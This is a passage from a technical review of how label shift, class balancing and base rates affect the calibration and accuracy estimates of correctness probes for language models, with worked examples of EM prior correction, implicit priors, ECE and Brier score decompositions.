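| Underconfident | 0.750 | 0.449 | 0.630 | 0 | 0.300 |

The overconfident scores imply that only 2.6% of wrong answers get the high score, but 20% actually do. EM therefore attributes too many of the high scores to right answers. The underconfident scores imply that 41% of wrong answers get the high score. If the underconfident scores were right, 41% of the new answers would have the high score even if every one of them were wrong, but only 37.1% do.

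The solution of Alexandari and colleagues is to recalibrate the scores before running EM, using held-out graded answers from the source questions. The usual method at the time, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a fitted constant T. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a fitted constant for each class. With two classes it reduces to an older method called Platt scaling:

recalibrated log-odds = (old log-odds) / T + c

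Setting T = 2 and c = 0 would fix the overconfident scores above. The constant c can correct scores that are too high or too low on average. Temperature scaling alone can't reliably do that, and it left large biases of this sort in experiments on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

They also recommend setting π to the mean recalibrated score on the held-out answers, instead of the share of those answers that are right. The two are equal if the recalibration leaves no average bias. If they differ, only the mean score keeps EM from finding a shift where there is none. With the overconfident scores and π = 0.70, the share of right answers, EM would estimate 0.729 on a fresh sample of source questions and adjust every score to match. With π = 0.716, the mean score, it would leave the scores unchanged.

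### When the scores fit two different accuracies

Neither EM nor matrix inversion tests for label shift. Suppose again that 37.1% of new answers score 0.9 and 62.9% score 0.4, but this time the chance of a right answer given the score has stayed the same, so 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 40% of those scored 0.4 are right. The accuracy is then 58.6%, and the raw scores are perfectly calibrated. EM still returns 0.300 because the scores are the same as before. Prior correction with that estimate would make the calibrated scores 28.6 points too low on average.

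A larger sample does not help, because both explanations predict the same unlabelled scores. Other explanations are possible too. If a stricter grader rejects some of the answers, the scores don't change, and EM returns the old base rate however far the accuracy has fallen.

When a probe can give more than two scores, some violations of label shift can be detected. Tasche points out that under label shift, matrix inversion should give the same result for any classifier that is at least somewhat informative. If different classifiers give clearly different results, label shift may not hold. Two thresholds on the same probe give two classifiers, which is enough for this check.

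In this example, a calibrated probe gives a score of 0.9 to 50% of source answers, 0.6 to 30% and 0.35 to 20%, so 70% of the answers are right. The table shows the results of both methods on three new sets of questions.

| Change | Share scored 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.35 | True accuracy | Inversion, accepting 0.9 only | Inversion, accepting 0.9 and 0.6 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 31% / 36% / 33% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
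| Fewer middling scores among both right and wrong answers | 37% / 10% / 53% | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a right answer given the score unchanged | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.615 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, the two thresholds give different estimates, which is evidence against label shift. The evidence is weak because the shares are close to those in the top row, and with 200 new answers the difference would be within sampling error. If the shares had been 31%, 36% and 33%, all the estimates would have been 0.30, although the accuracy would have been 61%. Matching estimates are therefore weak evidence for label shift.

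EM can still be right when it disagrees with matrix inversion. In the middle row, label shift doesn't hold, but the likelihood ratio at every score is unchanged, which is a case of Tasche's invariant density ratio. EM only needs those ratios to stay the same, while matrix inversion needs the acceptance rates to stay the same.

Tasche proves that EM and matrix inversion are both Fisher consistent under label shift, meaning that they give exactly the right answer when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. EM is also Fisher consistent whenever the likelihood ratios stay the same. His proof assumes correct likelihood ratios, which in practice means calibrated source scores. His numerical examples show that EM loses Fisher consistency when the likelihood ratios change as well.

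### Tests on simulated shifts

Researchers usually test these methods by simulation. They resample a labelled test set to change the class frequencies, hide the labels, and compare the estimated frequencies with the ones they chose.

In 2020, Alexandari and colleagues ran experiments on image classifiers and measured the squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, with the strongest shift and 8,000 examples, EM on uncalibrated scores had a median error of 0.0080, compared with 0.0009 for soft matrix inversion. Temperature scaling lowered EM's error only to 0.0069, but bias-corrected temperature scaling lowered it to 0.0002, well below the error of matrix inversion.

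A test on retinal photographs is closer to a correctness probe's situation, because it changed the proportion of healthy eyes from 73% to either 50% or 90%. At 50%, with 1,500 labelled examples for calibration, EM improved classification accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on uncalibrated scores and by 4.6 points after bias-corrected temperature scaling. One exception to the general pattern was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where a regularised form of matrix inversion estimated mild shifts slightly better than EM when samples were large.

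Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured the effect on calibration directly in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They studied models that receive an input and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The main one was Jev, a commercial model that its vendor describes as calibrated. For comparison, they trained a conventional text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, on labelled examples of each task. Two of the five datasets covered requests to digital assistants, and the other three covered financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question.

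They saved every model's probabilities on the original test sets, then drew new class frequencies at random and resampled the test examples to match. Their main test of EM used 50 sets of frequencies fixed in advance. ECE here measures the calibration of the probability a model gives its top-ranked option. Under shift, EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, but had no significant effect on the other three datasets.

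Another comparison, averaged over 200 simulated shifts, included an "oracle" correction that used the true new frequencies. It also included bias-corrected temperature scaling on labelled, unshifted data, followed by EM.

| Model and dataset | ECE, uncorrected | EM | Oracle | Recalibration, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
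| DeBERTa, financial sentiment | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.037 |

For Jev, EM achieved about two fifths of the oracle's improvement on financial sentiment and one fifth on hate speech. But even the oracle left an ECE of 0.183 on hate speech. Most of Jev's error there existed before any shift (its ECE on the original test set was 0.279), and correcting for the base rate cannot remove it. Recalibrating on labelled source data helped far more than knowing the new frequencies exactly. Someone with a poorly calibrated probe should probably recalibrate it on source answers before trying to estimate the target accuracy.

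In this study, calibration after EM also depended heavily on the source base rate supplied to it. Jev has no training data for these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues used its implicit prior, which they estimated as its average prediction on a separate set of unshifted examples. On financial sentiment, Jev's average probability for the neutral class was 41.0%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. When they used the true source frequencies instead, Jev's ECE under shift rose from 0.107 to 0.172, and that of a smaller model, Tev1-4B, rose from 0.090 to 0.412.

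If EM starts from 59.5% and the scores average 41.0%, the neutral class appears to have become rarer even when nothing has changed, and EM then lowers its probability further in each round. Alexandari and colleagues gave this reason for starting from the mean score. With the implicit prior, EM changed Jev's ECE on unshifted data by only 0.1 points on financial sentiment and 0.4 on hate speech. Similarly, if a correctness probe's scores average 0.5 on source questions that the model answers with 70% accuracy, EM should start from 0.5.

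Iqbal and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they distorted the probabilities. With three classes, the estimated frequencies were off by 0.015 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) when the probabilities were calibrated, 0.016 when they were overconfident, and 0.025 when they were underconfident. The uncorrected source frequencies were off by 0.283. Underconfidence also caused the largest error in the two-score example, but the errors there were far larger. The simulation's errors were probably smaller because its classes were easy to tell apart, so even a distorted probability clearly favored one class. Correctness probes with a discrimination slope of about 0.3 separate their two classes much less well, so miscalibration may cause larger errors for them than this simulation suggests.

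### Counting confident predictions

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a method that depends less on exact probabilities. It starts with the cases on which the classifier is most confident and counts how many the classifier assigns to each class. Then, for each remaining case in order of decreasing confidence, it corrects the probabilities with the current class frequencies, assigns the case to the most likely class and updates the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities for every case with the resulting frequencies and counts again. On simulated shifts of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, it consistently estimated the new frequencies better than EM with every calibration method they used.

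The method assumes an accurate classifier that is highly confident in most cases. Digit recognisers usually are, but many correctness probes aren't. Counting only the more likely verdict for each answer ignores the probability that the verdict is wrong. In the two-score example with 30% accuracy, counting every 0.9 as right and every 0.4 as wrong gives an estimate of 37.1%. Correcting the scores with that base rate gives 0.70 and 0.14, which lead to the same verdicts, so further updates wouldn't change the estimate. Tasche found a similar problem in CDE-Iterate, an older method that alternates between counting predicted classes and adjusting the decision threshold. He showed by counterexample that CDE-Iterate is not Fisher consistent, even under label shift.

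### Uncertainty in the estimate

EM and matrix inversion each return a single estimate, which can be quite imprecise. Suppose researchers have 1,000 graded source answers and 1,000 ungraded new ones for the two-score probe. By the usual large-sample approximation, the standard error of the matrix-inversion estimate is about 4 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% has a 95% interval from roughly 22% to 38%. With 200 answers of each kind, the interval widens to between 13% and 47%. Over half of the variance in this example comes from the graded source answers, so collecting more ungraded answers alone can remove less than half of it.

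In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) construct intervals that don't rely on a large-sample approximation. They compute a confidence interval for every entry of the confusion matrix and for the share of new cases assigned to each class. They then keep every set of base-rate ratios that is compatible with some combination of values inside those intervals. If label shift holds exactly, this region contains the true ratios with at least the chosen probability at any sample size. It is never wider than the region from an earlier method, which carries the intervals through each step of the matrix inversion.

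Ignoring this uncertainty affects any later step that uses the estimates. Li and colleagues used the estimated ratios to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets built from the single best estimate included the true label clearly less than 90% of the time, although the estimate was unbiased.

They also tested a real shift, from driving images taken in Singapore to images taken in Boston. Even with the true base-rate ratios, the prediction sets contained the right label less than 90% of the time, probably because the images within each class differed between the cities, which violates the label-shift assumption. The confidence regions did reach 90%, but partly because they were wide enough to make up for the violation. More data would narrow them and shrink that margin, while the assumption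 would still be violated.

Resampling by class can't reveal this kind of failure, because it guarantees label shift. Iqbal and colleagues therefore call their results "an optimistic case for prior correction". If researchers removed some of the right answers from a graded trivia set, EM with calibrated scores should recover the new accuracy, given enough answers, but the experiment wouldn't show how wrong answers to harder questions are scored. Failures in simulation are easier to interpret, because if EM does badly on uncalibrated scores even when label shift is guaranteed, the cause must be the scores or the sample size. There is no reason to expect EM to do better under a natural shift.

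## Balanced training and the prior it builds in

Estimating the share of right answers in new, unlabeled data requires knowing the base rate built into a probe's scores, and many researchers deliberately change that base rate during training. If most answers are right, a probe can achieve high accuracy by calling every answer right, so researchers often balance the training data to give right and wrong answers equal influence. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained logistic correctness probes with balanced class weights on five question sets and compared them by AUROC alone. Balancing has little effect on AUROC, but it changes the probe's probabilities by replacing the source base rate with an implicit prior near 50%.

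### Three ways to balance

Suppose a model answered 1,000 training questions and got 700 right. Subsampling discards 400 of the right answers at random, which leaves 300 right and 300 wrong. Because the discarded answers are chosen at random, subsampling deliberately creates label shift, and it changes the base-rate term in the log-odds from 0.847 to 0.

Class weighting keeps all 1,000 answers but multiplies the loss on each wrong answer by 7/3, so the two classes contribute equally to the total loss.

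The remaining method places the boundary midway between the average activation of right answers, μ₁, and that of wrong answers, μ₀. Its effect on the prior is visible in linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that assumes bell curves with the same spread. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* gives its intercept, which simplifies to

b = −½ w·(μ₁ + μ₀) + ln [π / (1 − π)]

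The first term alone puts a score of 0.5 at the midpoint, and the second moves the boundary towards the rarer class. Leaving out the second term means assuming a base rate of 50%. In the earlier example with activations centred on 1 and −1, the midpoint rule gives σ(2h), so an activation of 0 scores 0.5 instead of 0.70.

None of these methods removes the prior. A balanced score of 0.5 means the activation gives no evidence either way, so the answer's chance of being right equals the accuracy of the set it came from.

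| Balanced score | Probability at 70% accuracy | Probability at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Without this adjustment, a balanced probe is miscalibrated even on its own source questions. Under label shift, its mean score is 0.5 + (π′ − 0.5)D. With a discrimination slope D of 0.3, the mean is 0.56 at 70% accuracy, which is 14 points too low, and 0.44 at 30%, which is 14 points too high. A probe with the same slope trained on the natural proportions of the 70% set would be right on average at 70% and 28 points too high at 30%. Balancing limits the worst error when the target accuracy is unknown, but it introduces an error on the source questions that ordinary training would have avoided.

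### The implicit prior of a weighted loss

Let v₁ be the weight on right answers and v₀ the weight on wrong ones. If answers with a given activation are right with probability P and the probe scores them s, the expected loss is

−v₁ P ln s − v₀ (1 − P) ln (1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s / (1 − s) = (v₁ / v₀) · P / (1 − P)

Weighting therefore adds ln(v₁/v₀) to the log-odds of every answer. Only the base-rate term changes, and the probe behaves as if its source base rate had been

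implicit prior = v₁π / [v₁π + v₀(1 − π)]

Only the ratio of the weights matters. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) derives a similar result for squared error, where the bias disappears exactly when the ratio is correct, even if both weights are wrong. Extreme ratios distort scores severely. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) considers a weighting of 99 to 1, under which the best score for a case with a 1% chance is 0.5. Under the same weighting, the best score for a case with a 10% chance is 0.92.

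Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a weighted loss for probes on reasoning models, which often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. Their probe estimates whether each intermediate answer is right, so that the model can stop early. Right answers have weight w·α and wrong ones have weight 1, where w is the number of wrong training answers divided by the number of right ones, or (1 − π)/π. Substituting these weights into the formula cancels π:

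implicit prior = α / (1 + α)

The classes are exactly balanced when α = 1. Zhang and colleagues tried eight values of α from 0.3 to 3.0, which correspond to implicit priors from 23% to 75%, and chose among the resulting probes mainly by validation accuracy. The table shows the chosen values for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics datasets, and KnowLogic tests logical reasoning.

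| Training set | Share of answers right | Chosen α | Implicit prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 3.0 | 75% |
| MATH | 77% | 2.0 | 67% |
| AIME | 35% | 0.3 | 23% |
| KnowLogic | 44% | 0.7 | 41% |

The search largely undid the balancing. Across the 20 probes for the five models with published shares, the implicit prior is on average about 8 percentage points from the natural share of right answers, compared with 19 points under exact balancing. The likely reason is that validation accuracy counts a score above 0.5 as a prediction of "right", and this threshold works best when the scores suit the validation set's base rate. This may also explain how a weighted loss produced well-calibrated scores. On test questions from the same dataset, ECE was 0.10 or less for 21 of 24 probes. With α fixed at 1 and a discrimination slope of 0.3, the mean score on GSM8K would have been about 15 points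 too low.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, trained a probe to estimate the probability that a reasoning step contains a factual error, using the changes in the direction and length of the activation vector from layer to layer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system looks up medical evidence and rewrites the step. Errors made up 26.0% of the training steps and had a fixed weight of 3, so the implicit prior for an error is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.74), or about 51%.

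The error rate was 36.4% in the medical test set and 22.1% in the biology test set. Under label shift, a score of 0.5 would mean a 35% chance of an error in the medical set and a 21% chance in the biology set. With Qwen2.5-7B and the default threshold of 0.5, 50% of the flagged medical steps and 36% of the flagged biology steps were errors. If the scores were calibrated, more than half of the flagged steps would be errors in both sets, so the biology scores were too high, although factors other than the base rate may have contributed.

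Such scores may still be useful for deciding when to look something up. With a weight of 3, a threshold of 0.5 flags steps whose error probability on the training data exceeds 25%, which makes sense if missing an error is three times as bad as an unnecessary search. Zhao and colleagues report that results were robust for weights from 2 to 5. These weights correspond to implicit priors from 41% to 64%, so the probabilities would have varied considerably.

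### Finding the implicit prior when the weights are unknown

Scores that combine correct likelihood ratios with an implicit prior are calibrated on a set whose accuracy equals that prior. At that accuracy the mean score equals the accuracy, so the implicit prior can be calculated from graded source answers:

implicit prior = m₀ / (1 − m₁ + m₀)

If the mean score is 0.65 for right answers (m₁) and 0.35 for wrong answers (m₀), the implicit prior is 0.35/0.70, or 50%.

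The mean score, which Iqbal and colleagues used as the implicit prior, can be misleading for a balanced probe. With the same two means and a source accuracy of 70%, the mean score on the source questions is 0.56. EM started from 0.56 would detect no change on those questions and leave their scores 14 points too low on average. EM started from 0.50 would find the true accuracy of 70%. The mean score is therefore a suitable starting point for scores recalibrated to the source data's natural proportions, but not for a balanced probe's raw scores.

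### Where the formula is only approximate

The derivation assumes that the probe can reach the best score for every activation. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) checked the result on simulated data by comparing a reweighted logistic regression with an ordinary one with only its intercept changed. The two gave nearly the same probabilities, and reweighting hardly altered the direction w.

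*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) points out that class weights stop influencing a classifier once it separates the training classes perfectly. Correctness probes are prone to this because activation vectors have thousands of entries, and a linear probe can almost always separate the training answers when there are fewer answers than entries. A penalty on large probe weights or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, but either one also affects how far the class weights move the scores. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) calls the difference between the intended log-weight shift and the one a model actually learns "slippage". The implicit priors calculated above for regularised probes are therefore estimates, which can be checked against the mean scores of right and wrong answers.

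Some methods of balancing also change the distribution of activations within a class. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones. These needn't have the same distribution as the real examples, so balancing with them is not pure label shift. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested prior correction on tree-based classifiers trained with SMOTE. In one comparison, ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, not a significant change, and on the adult dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082.

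### Putting the base rate back

The sound way to use a balanced score f is to treat f/(1 − f) as a likelihood ratio. Prior correction then only has to put in g, the base rate where the probe is in use:

p = f·g / [f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to models that describe images, to estimate whether each object mentioned in a description is in the image. In its data, over 84% of the mentioned objects were correct, and errors were more common late in a description and among objects mentioned only once. A classifier can learn these surface patterns easily and neglect the evidence in the model's internal signals.

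Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small neural network f on internal signals (attention to the image and confidence in the chosen word) together with surface features. Balance the training data so that right and wrong mentions are equally common at each value of the surface features.
2. Train a second, simpler network g on the natural data to estimate the chance that a mention is correct from its position and repetition count alone.
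3. Combine f and g with the formula above.

Here each mention has its own base rate, g. Suppose f is 0.3, which is evidence against the object. The combined probability is 0.89 if g is 0.95 because the mention comes early, and 0.39 if g is 0.60 because it comes late. Using a separate base rate for each mention can therefore change the order of two scores, which prior correction with a single base rate can't do.

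For the image-description model LLaVA-1.5, Zohrabi and colleagues also tested f without g, using natural and balanced data for both training and testing.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 89.8% | 0.922 |
| Balanced | Natural | 87.2% | 0.923 |
| Natural | Balanced | 72.5% | 0.876 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 77.6% | 0.877 |

On each test set, balanced and ordinary training gave almost the same AUROC, but accuracy was higher when the training and test proportions matched. This is expected if balancing mainly moves the decision boundary. The complete method reached 90.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.935 on natural data. Restoring the base rate recovered the accuracy lost through balancing, but the final accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than with ordinary training.

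The gain was larger on cases the researchers selected to reverse the usual pattern, with wrong mentions in early positions and right mentions in late ones. Average accuracy on these cases was 62.3% with the complete method and 52.7% for a classifier trained directly on the natural data. When GPT-5 deleted the flagged objects from descriptions, the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% with the complete method and to 28.8% with a version without balancing or g. When the researchers instead used the scores to choose between candidate continuations, the two versions did about equally well (25.2% and 25.5%).

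These experiments measured neither ECE nor the Brier score, so they don't establish that the combined probabilities were calibrated. Because g reflects the data it was trained on, applying the method to a new domain, such as images on which the model makes more mistakes, would require a new g or an estimate of the new base rate.

The case for balancing a logistic probe's training data is fairly weak. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared ordinary and regularised logistic regression with and without balancing, in simulations and on the diagnosis of ovarian cancer. Subsampling, oversampling and SMOTE all led to strong overestimates of the rarer outcome's probability, and none raised AUROC. They improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but moving the threshold of a model trained without balancing had much the same effect.

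### Balancing with four classes

Balancing can also keep a probe from relying on misleading cues in the answers. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues append the word "True" or "False" to each question-answer pair and train the probe to predict whether that word is an accurate verdict. Right answers marked true, right answers marked false, wrong answers marked true and wrong answers marked false each make up a quarter of the training data. The length or style of an answer can't predict the verdict's accuracy on its own, because right and wrong answers are each followed by an accurate verdict half the time.

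The researchers trained neural-network probes on TriviaQA activations from three small language models. They tested the probes on new trivia questions and on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure entities. For comparison, they trained ordinary right-or-wrong probes on the last token of the answer.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA AUROC | HaluEval AUROC | PopQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
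| Gemma-2-2b | Four-class | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four-class | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four-class | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes ranked answers better in five of the six tests on other question sets, but worse on TriviaQA itself for Gemma and Llama. This pattern fits the explanation that ordinary probes rely partly on cues specific to the training set. However, the two kinds of probe read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network could still exploit a surface cue by combining it with the appended word. If short answers tend to be right, for example, it could learn to associate short answers with "True" and long ones with "False".

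The results concern ranking only, and the test sets could not be used to check whether the scores were calibrated at the models' natural accuracy. Every test answer appears once with each appended word, so exactly half of the verdicts are accurate in all three question sets. A probe that always output 0.5 would have an ECE of zero on each of them. When the appended word is "True", the score estimates the chance that the answer is right, but with an implicit prior near 50%, so it would need correcting wherever accuracy differs from 50%.

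The share of right answers in the ordinary probes' test sets doesn't match the model's natural accuracy either. They contain at most one right and one wrong answer per question, so a question that the model gets right 31 times out of 32 contributes one of each.

PopQA also shows why knowing the new accuracy might not be enough. Llama asked for clarification in 21.7% of its PopQA responses, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA, and the grading counted these responses as wrong. A substantial part of the wrong class was therefore a kind of response that was rare in the probe's training data, and this change within the class is not label shift.

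### Balancing within each question

Some researchers balance within each question, as *LUMOS* does, by pairing one right answer with one wrong answer. The overall implicit prior is again 50%, but the effect on the probe may be quite different because a question's difficulty no longer predicts the grade. What follows is inferred from how the training data are built, not from experimental results.

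In the earlier set, the model gets half the questions right 75% of the time and the other half right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is already 50%, so ordinary class weights change nothing, and a probe that reads only the question should output 0.75 for the easier questions and 0.25 for the harder ones. If the training data instead has one right and one wrong answer for every question, the probe's best output is 0.5 throughout. On a set containing only the harder questions, the first probe outputs 0.25 and is calibrated, while the second still outputs 0.5. The first probe needs no correction for the fall in accuracy because a change in the mix of difficulty is a covariate shift.

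Much of the signal that correctness probes detect seems to be question difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's activations often predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes trained on its own. Difficulty can also help predict correctness beyond the training set, since the question-only probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia predicted success on several other knowledge datasets.

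The same cue can mislead the probe if it means something different in the new domain. A probe might learn that long questions are hard because they were hard in the trivia set, and then give low scores on long but easy questions elsewhere. Balancing within questions protects against this error, but it leaves the probe with only the evidence that distinguishes answers to the same question, which was weak in the within-question comparison described earlier. Its mean score would then barely move when accuracy changes.

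HaloProbe's two-part design could keep both kinds of evidence. Researchers could train f on pairs of answers to the same question and g on the question alone, using the natural proportions. The formula would combine them, and only g would need revising if the relation between difficulty and accuracy changed in a new domain.

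## How differing accuracy distorts calibration scores

A probe's ECE and Brier score both depend on the share of answers that are right, so they can change when the probe is moved to new questions, even if it scores right answers and wrong answers exactly as before. Researchers often treat an increase in either measure as a sign that the probe has got worse, but it may only reflect a different share of right answers. Both measures can also improve while the probe gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

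### When ECE mostly reflects accuracy

A probe that scores every answer 0.7 has an ECE of 0 when the accuracy of the answers is 70% and an ECE of 0.4 when it is 30%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

When scores vary, the gap between the mean score and accuracy sets a minimum:

ECE ≥ |mean score − accuracy|

The mean gap lets scores that are too high in one bin cancel scores that are too low in another, but ECE doesn't, because it ignores the sign of each bin's error. ECE equals the absolute value of the mean gap if every bin errs in the same direction. This happens when label shift lowers accuracy for a previously calibrated probe, whose ECE is then the average error derived earlier, (π − π′)(1 − D).

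In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested two simple confidence measures on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to ten factual question sets. Raw probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, so it shrinks as answers get longer. Normalised probability is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The table shows four of the ten sets.

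| Question set | Accuracy | Raw: ECE | Raw: AUROC | Normalised: ECE | Normalised: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| MuSiQue | 13% | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Raw probability has a much higher ECE than normalised probability on TriviaQA and a much lower one on MuSiQue, yet normalised probability ranks answers better on both. Neither ECE adds much information beyond accuracy. On all ten sets, accuracy plus the ECE of normalised probability is between 0.78 and 0.84, as it would be if the mean score were about 0.8 on every set. The ECE of raw probability is always within about 7 points of accuracy, as expected from scores near zero.

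### The Brier score and its parts

A probe that assigns the base rate π to every answer does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score is π(1 − π), which is 0.21 when the model is 70% accurate and 0.06 when it is 6.6% accurate. A calibrated probe with D = 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.084 at 70% accuracy, so it would look worse than the uninformative probe at 6.6% accuracy.

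Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, argues that Brier scores are comparable only within one population. In his calculations, a prediction that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while moving to a population where the true probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1 adds 0.07, even if the predictions are perfect.

A formula from weather forecasting, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, splits the Brier score into three parts:

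Brier score = Σ nᵦ(sᵦ − aᵦ)² − Σ nᵦ(aᵦ − π)² + π(1 − π)

Here nᵦ is the share of answers in bin b, sᵦ their average score, aᵦ their accuracy, and π the accuracy of the whole set. The first sum is reliability, a squared counterpart of ECE. The second is resolution, which is large when some bins have much higher accuracy than others. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on π. The formula is exact if all answers in each bin have the same score.

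Hoessly shows that the uncertainty term, π(1 − π), is the highest expected Brier score that perfect predictions can have. Scores can fall below it because the Brier score subtracts resolution from uncertainty.

The table applies the formula to the earlier probe that gives only scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Case | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source questions, 70% right | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
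| Label shift to 30% | 0.171 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.159 |
| Label shift, after prior correction | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Covariate shift to 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| Constant score of 0.7, 30% right | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.370 |

The uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same at 70% and 30% accuracy, so the changes in the score come from calibration error and resolution. Label shift raises the score by 0.069, and prior correction removes only 0.039 of that. The remaining 0.030 is lost resolution, although AUROC is still 0.86. Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term therefore wouldn't fully remove the effect of the base rate either.

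### Low ECE from scores near the base rate

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence signals on 842 test questions in factual recall and mathematics. The Qwen2.5 models got 28% of these questions right. The first signal was verbal confidence: the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted the label to a probability. The second was a probe, a logistic regression on activations at the last token of the prompt. The third was agreement among ten sampled answers. The researchers calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and task.

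| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never exceeded 0.50 after calibration, so it stayed near the base rate and separated right from wrong answers poorly. A constant score of 0.28 would have had an ECE of about 0 and a Brier score of 0.202. Verbal confidence improved on that Brier score by 15%, the probe by 25% and agreement by 28%.

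The probe's results are only indirect evidence about correctness probes, because Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. The resolution figures may also be too favourable to all three signals. Calibrating each combination separately moves its scores towards its own accuracy, so a signal gains resolution just from the difference between easy and hard tasks. This step raised the rank correlation between verbal confidence and the probe across all questions from 0.086 to 0.83, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty.

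Temperature scaling can have a similar effect. Ni and colleagues tested a temperature-scaling method called Thermometer, which had an average ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.59 on five question sets. A confidence predictor that they trained partly on 1,000 graded answers had a similar ECE, 0.05, but an AUROC of 0.84. High temperatures had pulled Thermometer's scores towards average accuracy without making them better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the scaled confidence of the model Jais was close to the base rate for almost every question. Its ECE was small, but its AUROC was at most 0.600.

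### Holding accuracy fixed

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, examined whether the better-calibrated of two models stays ahead once accuracy is equal. They equalised accuracy in three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights one model's answers. To bring 70% accuracy down to 30%, each right answer gets a weight of 3/7 and each wrong one a weight of 7/3.
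- Candidate alignment has both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains one answer from each.

The researchers compared large models with small ones, and reasoning modes with faster modes, on five question sets. In 265 of 720 comparisons (37%), the model with the better ECE or Brier score became the worse one. Some of these reversals probably reflect sampling error, since only 122 held in at least 95% of bootstrap resamples. Reversals were generally much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other.

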